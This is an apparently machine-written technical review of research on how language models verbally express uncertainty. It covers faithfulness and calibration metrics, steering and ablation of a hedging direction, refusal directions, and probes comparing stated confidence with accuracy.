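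The direction therefore probably reflects the difference between flat answers and refusals more than that between flat answers and hedged ones. The prompt that invites hedging may have produced more hedges than usual, but most of them would fall in the unused middle of the scale. The direction could still control hedging, and in the Manhattan example the model hedged before it refused. Showing that the direction controls hedging in general requires counting hedged answers and refusals separately, because a rise in average VU could come from either.

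### Faithful wording and calibrated wording

Wording is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, and calibrated if it matches the facts. For an answer that makes one claim, Yona and colleagues define

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|,

where confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. For longer answers, they average the gap over the claims. If 8 of the 20 samples are compatible with "Bournemouth", the confidence is 0.4. The flat answer, with a decisiveness of 1, has a faithfulness of only 0.4, while "maybe Bournemouth", with a decisiveness of 0.5, reaches 0.9. The city's actual rank plays no part in either score.

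Calibration means the same thing for wording as for numerical confidence. If listeners take "probably" to mean 70 percent, about 70 percent of the claims worded that way should be true.

Yona and colleagues describe a case where faithful wording is not calibrated. A model trained on conspiracy forums may repeat the same false claim in every sample. Stating the claim flatly is faithful, but calibration would require the model to express doubt that its samples do not show. Wording can also be calibrated without being faithful. If a model puts "probably" before every answer and is right 70 percent of the time, its wording is calibrated, but it hedges equally on answers it always repeats and on answers that change between samples.

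Yona and colleagues argue that if a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, which is useless to readers. Matching the wording to the model's own uncertainty (faithfulness) is a weaker requirement, because the model in principle always has access to that uncertainty. But faithful wording helps readers find the truth only as far as the model's uncertainty tracks its errors.

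To score a whole dataset, Yona and colleagues give each level of confidence equal weight. A model that always answers flatly then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, which averages 0.5. In 2024, they tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges corresponded only weakly to the models' confidence.

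*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with ordinary prompts, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Wording alone cannot explain some of the lowest scores behind these averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset, but even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 if each answer made a single claim and the answers were spread evenly over all confidence levels. Even without these cases, simple prompts leave much room for improvement.

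Liu and colleagues also compared faithfulness with the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' sampling-based confidence. The correlation across datasets and prompts ranged from −0.31 for one model to 0.58 for another. Since a lower ECE is better, a positive correlation means that wording was more faithful where confidence matched accuracy less well. Improving either faithfulness or calibration therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other.

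### How consistently models use "likely"

Faithfulness scores assume that a model's words mean what people take them to mean. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" in its own sense, which a reader could learn. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 11 datasets with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. For each phrase, they averaged the model's sampling-based confidence over the sentences that contained it.

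The table shows some of their results for Qwen3 32B. SimpleQA has short, difficult factual questions, HaluEval has questions about whether a response contains a hallucination, and SciQ has science exam questions.

| Average confidence when the model writes | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
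| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence often varies more with the dataset than with the hedge it uses. Its confidence is much higher when it writes "possibly" in a science answer than when it writes "likely" in a PopQA answer. People take "likely" to mean about 70 percent, so the word overstates the model's confidence on SimpleQA and understates it on SciQ.

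The other models showed the same problem to different degrees. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence from one part of a dataset to predict confidence on another part, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. With an average from a different dataset, it was 0.12 to 0.29. Larger models tended to be more stable. A prompt telling the model that it has excellent awareness of its own confidence did not help, although similar prompts had improved faithfulness in *MetaFaith*. In all four models tested with it, the average confidences of different phrases moved closer together, so the choice of phrase became less informative.

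Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement. For example, Qwen3 32B wrote that it was uncertain whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and this sentence received a confidence of 1.00. The samples may have agreed about the uncertainty rather than the birthplace. The list of uncertainty phrases also included "often", which can express frequency rather than uncertainty.

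*“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a collection of human uncertainty phrases. It found that models use the phrases differently from people, but that the phrases carry a useful signal of a model's confidence even when read with their human meanings.

Much of this signal may come from whether a model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's phrases by average confidence and checked whether the order held from one dataset to another. The rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but the ranking counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that entry, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and also for nine other models. Most models therefore separate hedged from unhedged statements more consistently than "likely" from "possibly".

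## Is hedging governed by a single direction?

Ji and colleagues write that verbal uncertainty is "mediated by a single direction" in a model's activations. They support the claim with three findings. First, questions that the model answers without hedging and questions that it answers with hedging produce separate clusters of activations. Second, the direction from the unhedged cluster to the hedged one is similar across question datasets. Third, adding this direction to the activations makes answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it makes them sound more certain. But a model with several independent ways of producing a hedge could show the same three results, so further evidence is needed to show that only one direction is involved.

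### Extracting the direction

Ji and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They sampled 10,000 training questions from each of TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open (which is drawn from web searches). The method has five steps.

1. Sample several answers to each question, using the prompt that invites hedging.
2. Average the judge's verbal uncertainty scores for each question.
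3. Keep only the questions with the highest and lowest averages.
4. Record the residual-stream vector at each question's last token, at every layer.
5. At each layer, take the difference between the two sets' means and rescale it to length one.

If *u<sub>l</sub>* is the doubtful mean at layer *l* and *c<sub>l</sub>* is the flat mean, the verbal uncertainty feature (VUF) at that layer is

*r<sub>l</sub>* = (*u<sub>l</sub>* − *c<sub>l</sub>*) / ‖*u<sub>l</sub>* − *c<sub>l</sub>*‖.

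The direction is taken at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so it can't simply reflect words such as "maybe" in the answer. It separates out questions that are about to get a hedged answer, and it may also reflect other things those questions have in common.

### Separation and agreement across datasets

Ji and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the two directions in which they vary most. From the middle layers onward, the questions answered flatly and those answered with doubt formed two clusters that a straight line could divide. The method doesn't use the labels, so the difference between the two sets must be among the largest differences between these questions. However, keeping only the extremes exaggerates the gap. Height varies continuously, but a plot of only the tallest and shortest tenth of a crowd would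 also show two clusters.

Good separation between two sets of activations suggests that a direction controls the behaviour, but doesn't prove it. Bhattarai and Alhanai built synthetic activations with a known true direction and found that the better the two sets separated, the closer the difference in means was to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). But in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated the activations had little effect when used to steer Llama 3.1 8B on a task with conflicting formatting instructions. It raised the rate of the target behaviour only from 13.2 to 15.6 percent, while an average of several probe directions raised it to 53.0 percent.

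The VUFs from the three datasets had high cosine similarity, particularly from the middle layers onward. Ji and colleagues used this agreement, together with the plots, to decide to steer layers 15 to 31 in Llama and Mistral and 16 to 27 in Qwen, roughly the upper half of each network. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) instead tried candidate directions from every layer and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

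Agreement across the three datasets makes it unlikely that the VUF reflects a quirk of one of them. It could still reflect something else that accompanies doubtful answers in all three, such as the obscurity of the subject.

Matched questions can reduce this problem. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for directions that make Qwen3 4B abstain, or withhold an answer. For abstention due to missing knowledge, they paired questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel. The resulting directions changed abstention more than directions from unmatched sets did. The test questions came from the same templates, which favoured the matched directions, but the result suggests that unmatched sets, like those behind the VUF, give a less precise direction.

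The "single direction" is also a separate vector at each layer. To steer Llama, Ji and colleagues add 17 vectors, one at each chosen layer, at every token position. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so if all 17 vectors pointed the same way, a push of 1 at each layer would add up to a push of 17 by the end. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding a vector at only one layer. The hedging results don't show whether steering at one layer would be enough.

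### Pushing the wording both ways

Ji and colleagues then varied the steering strength α and measured the average verbal uncertainty of the answers. Uncertainty rose when α was positive and fell when it was negative, and the change grew with the size of α. This held for all three models on all three datasets. A VUF extracted from TriviaQA could also make answers to NQ-Open and PopQA questions sound more or less uncertain.

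The effect reverses with the sign of the push, which suggests that the push does more than disrupt the network. Disruption alone might make the answers more hesitant, but there would be little reason for the opposite push to make them more assertive.

Qwen responded much less than the other two models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the last step of the extraction, which gives every VUF a length of one. Qwen's activations are larger, so its flat and doubtful clusters lie further apart. If the clusters were 10 units apart in one model and 40 in another, steering with α = 1 would cover a tenth of the distance in the first and a fortieth in the second. The explanation is plausible, and in later experiments they allowed α to go up to 3 in Qwen, compared with 1 in Llama. But a model that was harder to steer for some other reason would also need a larger α. A better test would be to set α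 as a fraction of the distance between each model's clusters and see whether the three models then responded similarly.

A more serious worry is circularity, because the same judge chose the questions and graded the steered answers. If the judge were really scoring politeness, the extracted direction would control politeness, and steering along it would still change the judge's scores. To test this, Ji and colleagues extracted a second direction using the embedding method, which scores answers by their similarity to stock phrases of doubt. Steering along this direction also moved the judge's scores up and down, though this check covered only Llama and TriviaQA. Four of the authors also rated 50 answers by hand, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's scores.

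These checks make it unlikely that the judge measures something unrelated to doubt. They don't show whether the direction controls hedging or refusal, because both count as doubt in every check.

### Would hedging survive without it?

If adding a direction makes a model hedge, the direction is sufficient for hedging. To show that it is also necessary, researchers would have to remove it and find that the hedging stops. Ji and colleagues describe steering with a negative coefficient α as "removing" the verbal uncertainty feature (VUF), but this subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations, which doesn't generally reduce their component along it to zero.

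The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Its direction was (0.6, 0.8), and one of its doubtful activations was (5, 6), with a position of 7.8 along that direction. Subtracting 5 units of the direction gives (2, 2), at position 2.8, which is where a flat question lies. The activation still has a position along the direction, and other questions keep their distances from it. Removal, usually called ablation, subtracts the activation's whole component along the direction:

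*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*.

This turns (5, 6) into (0.32, −0.24), which is at position 0 along the direction. Every other activation also moves to position 0, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish questions the model hedges on from those it answers flatly. If the model still hedged on the same questions, it would have to be using something other than this direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, require a refusal direction to pass two tests. Adding more of the direction to the activations must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. The VUF passes a version of the first test, but Ji and colleagues did not run the second.

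*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) comes closest to an ablation test for hedging. It tests Qwen3 4B on short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The correct answer is "maybe", or "yes" if the puzzle also rules out the red box.

They then analysed the model with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on the uncertain puzzles and by how strongly they pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" rather than "is" or "did". On puzzles where the model had correctly hedged, they reduced the 20 highest-ranked uncertainty features in steps.

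| Strength of the 20 features | Answers still correctly hedged |
|---|---|
| Normal | 99% |
| 75% | 69% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 25% | 16% |
| Off | 0% |

Reducing random sets of 20 features had no effect. Switching off the 20 highest-ranked certainty features also had no effect on puzzles with a definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it.

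Hedging in these puzzles does depend on a small, identifiable set of features, but twenty features spread over ten layers are not a single direction. The result also follows partly from how the features were chosen, since the researchers selected features that promote "might" and then found that "might" disappeared without them. Their transfer tests are more convincing. When they tripled the strength of the same features on puzzles where the model had wrongly committed to an answer, 30 of 82 answers changed to "I don't know", a phrase they had not used to select the features. The same increase raised accuracy on uncertain puzzles from 44 to 57 percent in Italian and from 64 to 71 percent in Chinese. The other 52 wrong answers did not change to "I don't know", so hedging and declining to answer probably share only part of their mechanism.

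Mazzaccara and colleagues say their results confirm the linear dimension found by Ji and colleagues, but did not compare their features with a VUF. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) lists more than one hedging feature within a single layer of gpt-oss-20b. One responds most to "perhaps", "maybe" and "possibly", and another to "Maybe", "Probably" and "Might". The two may differ mainly in whether the word starts a sentence, so they are weak evidence for different kinds of doubt.

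### What happened to the single refusal direction

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than hedging, and the claim that a single direction governs refusal has become harder to defend. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered three models along each of its 11 refusal directions and also ablated each direction. The test was designed so that the models refused half of the harmful prompts before steering.

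| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused after steering, range over 11 directions | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Refusals that stopped after ablation, range over 11 directions | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals that stopped after ablating one direction from all 11 sets mixed | 81% | 70% | 87% |

In Gemma, every direction was sufficient to produce refusal, but none was close to necessary. The same could be true of the VUF, since a strong response to steering is little evidence of what ablation would do. However, the mixed direction is some evidence for the original claim, because removing that single vector stopped most refusals. The narrow directions may be poor estimates of a shared one. If so, a VUF drawn from several datasets, like the one Ji and colleagues used for their correction, would be a better candidate for a single direction governing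 hedging than a VUF drawn from one dataset.

The 11 directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because most of the directions were differences from the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts. Subtracting one mean from each of two others gives vectors with a cosine of exactly 0.5 if all three means are equally far from a common centre, in directions at right angles to one another. The ablation results are therefore better evidence of a shared component than the cosines. The VUFs from different datasets don't have this problem, because each dataset supplies its own flat questions.

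Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting means. They found cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. A difference in means gives only one vector, and we can't tell from it whether that vector lies inside a cone.

But several directions can control hedging even if there is only one mechanism. Suppose a model hedges whenever the sum of two activation entries exceeds 6, and that the entries are (1, 1) for questions it answers flatly and (4, 4) for questions it hedges on. Adding 5 to either entry in the first case makes the model hedge, and setting either entry to zero in the second stops it. Both axes pass both tests, although they are at right angles, and so does every direction between them. Yet the later layers use only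 the sum. For the same reason, a successful ablation of the VUF would show that it is necessary for hedging, but not that it is the only such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues added a stricter condition, that intervening on one direction must leave the model's use of the other unaffected, and still found several directions for refusal.

Some evidence on refusal instead favors a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) looked for refusal cones that work across languages in three models. Directions after the first separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well, and by the third dimension the weakest directions in the cone barely separated them. The paper calls refusal across languages "effectively one-dimensional".

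The work of Itai and colleagues is closer to hedging because it includes abstention for lack of knowledge. They extracted separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, each from 64 matched pairs. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosines between them were 0.09 to 0.19. These are five to ten times the typical chance value in a model with 2,560 dimensions, but they correspond to angles of 79 to 85 degrees. The three directions therefore have a small common part but are largely different. The directions for the categories of uncertainty in *U-Space* overlapped more but were still distinct.

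Even a small overlap between two directions can matter when the push is large. Itai and colleagues mostly steered with a push of 16. With a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 along the missing-knowledge direction also moves the activation by about 3 along the harmful-request direction. This may explain some of the side effects they observed, but not their asymmetry. Steering along the harmful-request direction changed how often the model abstained on ambiguous questions, but steering along the ambiguity direction did not change its refusals of harmful requests. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the difference must come from how the later layers use the activations.

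### Different vectors, same effect

Steering results also can't identify a single vector, even if the model uses only one direction. In the first section's toy model, the later layers used only the first entry to choose between flat and hedged wording. Steering along (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0) or (0.6, −0.8) would have the same effect on the wording, so no test based on the model's answers could tell them apart.

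Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For small pushes, a matrix *J* describes how a change in the activations alters the model's output scores. If *J* maps a vector *w* to zero, then steering with *v* + *w* has the same effect as steering with *v*, however long *w* is. They expect such vectors to be common in large models.

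They also ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to the text. The average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and anything below 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible. They then compared each difference-in-means vector with one from principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text were again similar.

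The theoretical argument is sound, but the experiments are less persuasive. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart and had almost the same effect. If the first controlled sentiment, the second should have pushed partly the other way. The effects would also be similar if neither vector did much, and comparing the vectors only with each other can't rule that out.

This kind of non-uniqueness weakens the claim about hedging less than the refusal results do. It means the VUF may contain components that have no effect, so its exact angle to another direction is weak evidence. It doesn't imply that the model has a second way to hedge.

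### Doubtful wording, refusal or an unfamiliar name

The VUF might also represent something other than wording. Ji and colleagues recorded it at the end of the question, so it could be an internal signal that the model lacks the answer, which later leads the model to hedge.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features of this kind in Google's Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. At the last token of a name, some features were active almost exclusively for people and things the model knew, and others almost exclusively for those it didn't. Strengthening a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer.

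Lindsey and colleagues (2025), as described by Itai and colleagues, found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features for known entities suppress this circuit, and when they do so by mistake, the model hallucinates. Mazzaccara and colleagues found the reverse in logic puzzles, where certainty was the default and uncertainty had to override it. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that "it might be in the blue box" and "I don't know who that is" could come from different mechanisms, even though both sound doubtful.

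If the VUF were mainly a signal for unfamiliar names, subtracting it would act much like strengthening a known-entity feature, and the model would hedge less because it treated the subject as familiar. Adding it would make the model treat a familiar subject as unfamiliar. The dose-response results fit this account as well as they fit a direction for wording. The Manhattan example fits it less well, since under moderate steering the model said it was not certain but still named the Harlem River. One example isn't enough to decide between the two accounts.

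The other possibility is that the direction governs refusal. Steering turned the model's correct answer about the 2013 Grand National into a refusal on the grounds that it had no access to real-time data. This is a stock reason for refusing, but it doesn't apply to a race run years before the model was trained.

A refusal direction extracted from harmful requests can also affect whether a model admits ignorance. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model at first reasoned that it didn't recall such a character. After the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist. Similarly, the VUF may represent something other than doubtful wording, even though it changes how doubtful an answer sounds.

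Ji and colleagues did not compare the VUF with known-entity features or with a refusal direction. Doing so would help show whether a single direction governs hedging, as would extracting the VUF from matched questions, ablating it, and counting hedged answers and refusals separately. The evidence so far shows that, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding or subtracting one vector at each of the upper layers is enough to make short factual answers sound more or less doubtful.

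## Is expressed uncertainty separate from internal uncertainty?

Ji and colleagues found only a moderate link between the uncertainty a model expresses in words and its internal uncertainty, which leaves a mismatch that steering along the verbal uncertainty feature (VUF) could correct. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They concluded that models store stated confidence in one direction and their chance of being right in another.

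Saying that expressed and internal uncertainty are separate can mean that they are weakly correlated across questions, that the model stores them in different directions, or that changing one doesn't change the other. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose obscure subjects make a model's answers vary and also make it hedge, through unrelated mechanisms. The variation and the hedging would correlate strongly, yet suppressing the hedges would not make the answers agree. Or suppose internal doubt does cause hedging, but the model also hedges on every medical question, however sure it is. On a dataset full of medical questions, the correlation would be weak despite the causal link. Quantities stored in perpendicular directions in one layer can still affect each other, because the next layer may read from one direction and write to the other.

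### Correlation across questions

For each question, Ji and colleagues compared the semantic entropy of the sampled answers with the verbal uncertainty (VU) of the wording. The table gives the correlations before steering and the share of PopQA questions that each model refused to answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Refused on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 42.8% |
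| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14.0% |

With roughly 1,000 test questions per dataset, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.03, so chance can't explain the spread from 0.05 to 0.71. All three smaller models have their strongest correlation on TriviaQA and their weakest on PopQA. The larger Llama model has a higher correlation than the smaller one on every dataset, by 0.12 on TriviaQA, 0.11 on NQ-Open and 0.54 on PopQA.

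Part of the difference on PopQA comes from consistent refusals, which have zero entropy but high VU. Suppose that half of 70 questions have high entropy, half have high VU, and the two measures agree on 56 of them. The correlation is then 0.6. Adding 30 questions that the model always refuses lowers it to 0.23, even though the first 70 are unchanged. The smaller Llama model consistently refuses close to 30% of PopQA questions, so its correlation of 0.05 understates how well its wording follows its uncertainty when it does answer.

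The larger Llama model refused a third as often, which probably explains some of its advantage. The lower refusal rate can't explain all of it, because Mistral refused about as rarely and had a correlation of only 0.15. Model size may therefore matter, but a single large model is weak evidence.

A broader study doesn't support a general effect of model size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. They correlated each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The average correlation across questions was 0.135. The correlation tended to rise with size among base models, but stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned models, the kind Ji and colleagues used. These measures differ from hedging and semantic entropy,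 so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to how widely the scores spread. If a model always rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, its ratings have little room to correlate with anything, and large instruction-tuned models often give almost all their probability to one answer. But narrow spread does not explain the 0.71 correlation in the table well. The larger Llama model answered 87 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an average VU of 0.06 on its right answers, so its scores were probably bunched together, which should have lowered the correlation.

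The correlation also depends on the level of analysis. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt before correlating them, the correlation was 0.48. The correlation across individual questions, which a reader needs when deciding whether to trust one answer, was much lower.

Measurement error also lowers all of these figures. If each measure correlated at 0.8 with the quantity it is meant to measure, and their errors were independent, two perfectly correlated quantities would appear to correlate at only 0.64. Semantic entropy has such errors, as in the Grand National example, so the true link between wording and uncertainty is likely to be stronger than the correlations in the table.

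Still, the two measures don't carry the same information. When Ji and colleagues added verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy, the AUROC for detecting the smaller Llama model's false answers rose from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA. It rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, where the measures correlate more strongly. Ji and colleagues don't count refusals as false answers, so some of the gain on PopQA may come from spotting refusals.

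### Two probes at nearly right angles

Miao and Ungar looked for separateness in the activations instead. They worked with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. They used three prompts:

- **Correctness prompt.** The model solves the problem, with no mention of confidence.
- **Confidence prompt.** The model rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it can solve the problem, and does not solve it.
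- **Joint prompt.** The model does both.

For each question, they sampled 50 answers and computed the share that were right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activation at the last token of the correctness prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, an activation's position along the probe's direction correlated at 0.80 with accuracy. So the model's activations contain much information about whether it will answer correctly, even when it hasn't been asked how confident it is.

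A second probe predicted the stated number from activations under the confidence prompt. On held-out questions, R², the share of variation that a probe's predictions account for, reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to rate itself well but doesn't use it when producing the rating.

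Comparing a single pair of vectors might miss an overlap in other directions, so they also compared ten directions for each quantity. To find them, they reduced the activations to the 200 directions with the most variation and trained a probe. Then they removed the probe's direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had ten directions.

They compared the two sets using principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any combination of vectors from one set and any combination from the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen. The average angle was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets of the same size. The smallest angle was 56.8 degrees at layer 3 and more than 62 degrees at later layers. For random sets of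 ten directions in 200 dimensions, it is typically about 66 degrees, so the two sets may overlap slightly.

Finally, they deleted one quantity's ten directions from the activations and retrained the probe for the other.

| Directions deleted | R² kept by the confidence probe | R² kept by the accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for accuracy | 96–99% | About 0% |
| Ten for stated confidence | About 0% | 72–96% |

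This removal test is better evidence than the cosine because it measures whether the information remains. Most of it did, but at one layer the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its R², so the separation is incomplete.

### What a cosine near zero can show

Two random vectors in Qwen2.5 7B's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a cosine below 0.04 is close to chance. It doesn't mean that the model has learned to keep expressed and internal uncertainty separate.

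It also doesn't show that the two probes give unrelated predictions. Suppose activations have two entries, and one probe has weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first entry, while the other has weights (0, 1), so it reads only the second. The weights are at right angles, but if four questions have the activations (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), the probes' readings correlate at 0.8.

Two probes can also point in similar directions but have uncorrelated readings. Suppose the two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9. Probes with weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but their readings have a correlation of zero, because the first entry contributes 9 to their covariance and the second contributes −9.

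A modified cosine avoids this problem by taking account of how the activations vary. For weights *v* and *w* and the activations' covariance matrix Σ, it is

*v*ᵀΣ*w* / √(*v*ᵀΣ*v* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*),

which equals the correlation between the two probes' readings. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested it on probes that separate true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another. The modified cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In one simulation, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 1 percent.

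Miao and Ungar also took the top five directions for each quantity and found the combination from each set whose readings correlated most strongly across questions. This correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and reached 0.40. It is the best match among many combinations, so it overstates the typical correlation, but it shows that nearly perpendicular directions can have somewhat correlated readings.

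Even two directions for the same quantity can be nearly perpendicular. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained a probe to predict people's birth years from Llama 2 7B's activations. They also searched for the direction along which copying an activation's position from one person to another best changed the model's answer. The two directions were 84.7 degrees apart, and the corresponding angle was 89.8 degrees in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Copying positions along the probe's direction had almost no effect on the birth year the model gave.

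The cause was the way ordinary regression sets its weights. If a direction has variance σ² across *n* examples and covariance *c* with the target, its weight is

*c* / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where λ is the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. With a suitable penalty, the angle in Llama fell from 84.7 to 26.3 degrees. Miao and Ungar did use a penalty, so their probes should suffer less from this problem. But they chose its strength by how well the probe predicted, and Emneby and colleagues found that good prediction doesn't guarantee a direction that the model uses.

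The vector that a model adds to represent a feature can also differ from the vector that best reads the feature out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a feature's readout vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that represent other features, but not to their readout vectors. For example, suppose a model represents one feature by adding multiples of (1, 0) and another by adding multiples of (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these vectors is 0.8. The readout vectors that read each feature without interference from the other are (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), and their cosine is −0.8.

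The choice of vector also made a difference in practice. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six kinds of self-assessment in five models. The probes' weights had an average cosine below 0.06 with each other in every model, yet a single shared component accounted for 68 to 97 percent of the variation among the corresponding differences in means. Low cosines between probe weights therefore seem to be common, even where the underlying activations change in similar ways. Miao and Ungar's differences in means for accuracy and stated confidence had a cosine of up to 0.26 under the confidence prompt, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found cosines of 0.35 to 0.80 between similar directions in two Gemma models.

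Some of the angle between the two probes could also come from the prompts. Miao and Ungar trained the accuracy probe on activations under the correctness prompt and the confidence probe on those under the confidence prompt. A probe's weights depend on how the activations vary, and this may differ between a model that is about to solve a problem and one that is about to write a number.

The tests with ten directions avoid this mismatch by using what the paper calls "matched activations", though it does not specify which prompt produced them. But accuracy was much harder to predict from these activations. The part of the R² for accuracy that the confidence directions could not account for was only 0.17 to 0.28, compared with a total R² of up to 0.55 in the main experiment. So the removal test mostly shows that a weak accuracy signal remains after the confidence directions are removed.

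A simpler reason to expect different directions is that the base models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Probes trained to predict two weakly related sets of numbers will usually end up with different weights, and to that extent the angle is just another measure of the weak correlation. These results also all concern confidence stated as a number. Ji and colleagues compared VUFs with one another but not with a direction for semantic entropy, so the angle between the directions for hedged wording and internal uncertainty remains unmeasured.

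### Does reasoning reverse the relationship?

Miao and Ungar also claim that solving a problem disrupts a model's rating of its own confidence, which they call the reasoning contamination effect. For each prompt, they computed the cosine between the difference-in-means directions for stated confidence and for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine rose from about zero in the early layers to 0.26 at layer 21. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

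A cosine of −0.63 is far outside the range for random vectors, so the two conditions differ in some way. Miao and Ungar suggest that signs of effort wrongly register as engagement in the model, which inflates its confidence on the hardest problems.

The experimental design doesn't fit that explanation. The joint prompt printed in the paper's appendix tells the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem step by step. A language model's later tokens can't affect its earlier ones, so if the model followed this order, the written solution could not have influenced the rating. Miao and Ungar also say they took all activations from the end of the prompt. The model hadn't written anything by then, so written reasoning can't have caused the negative cosine.

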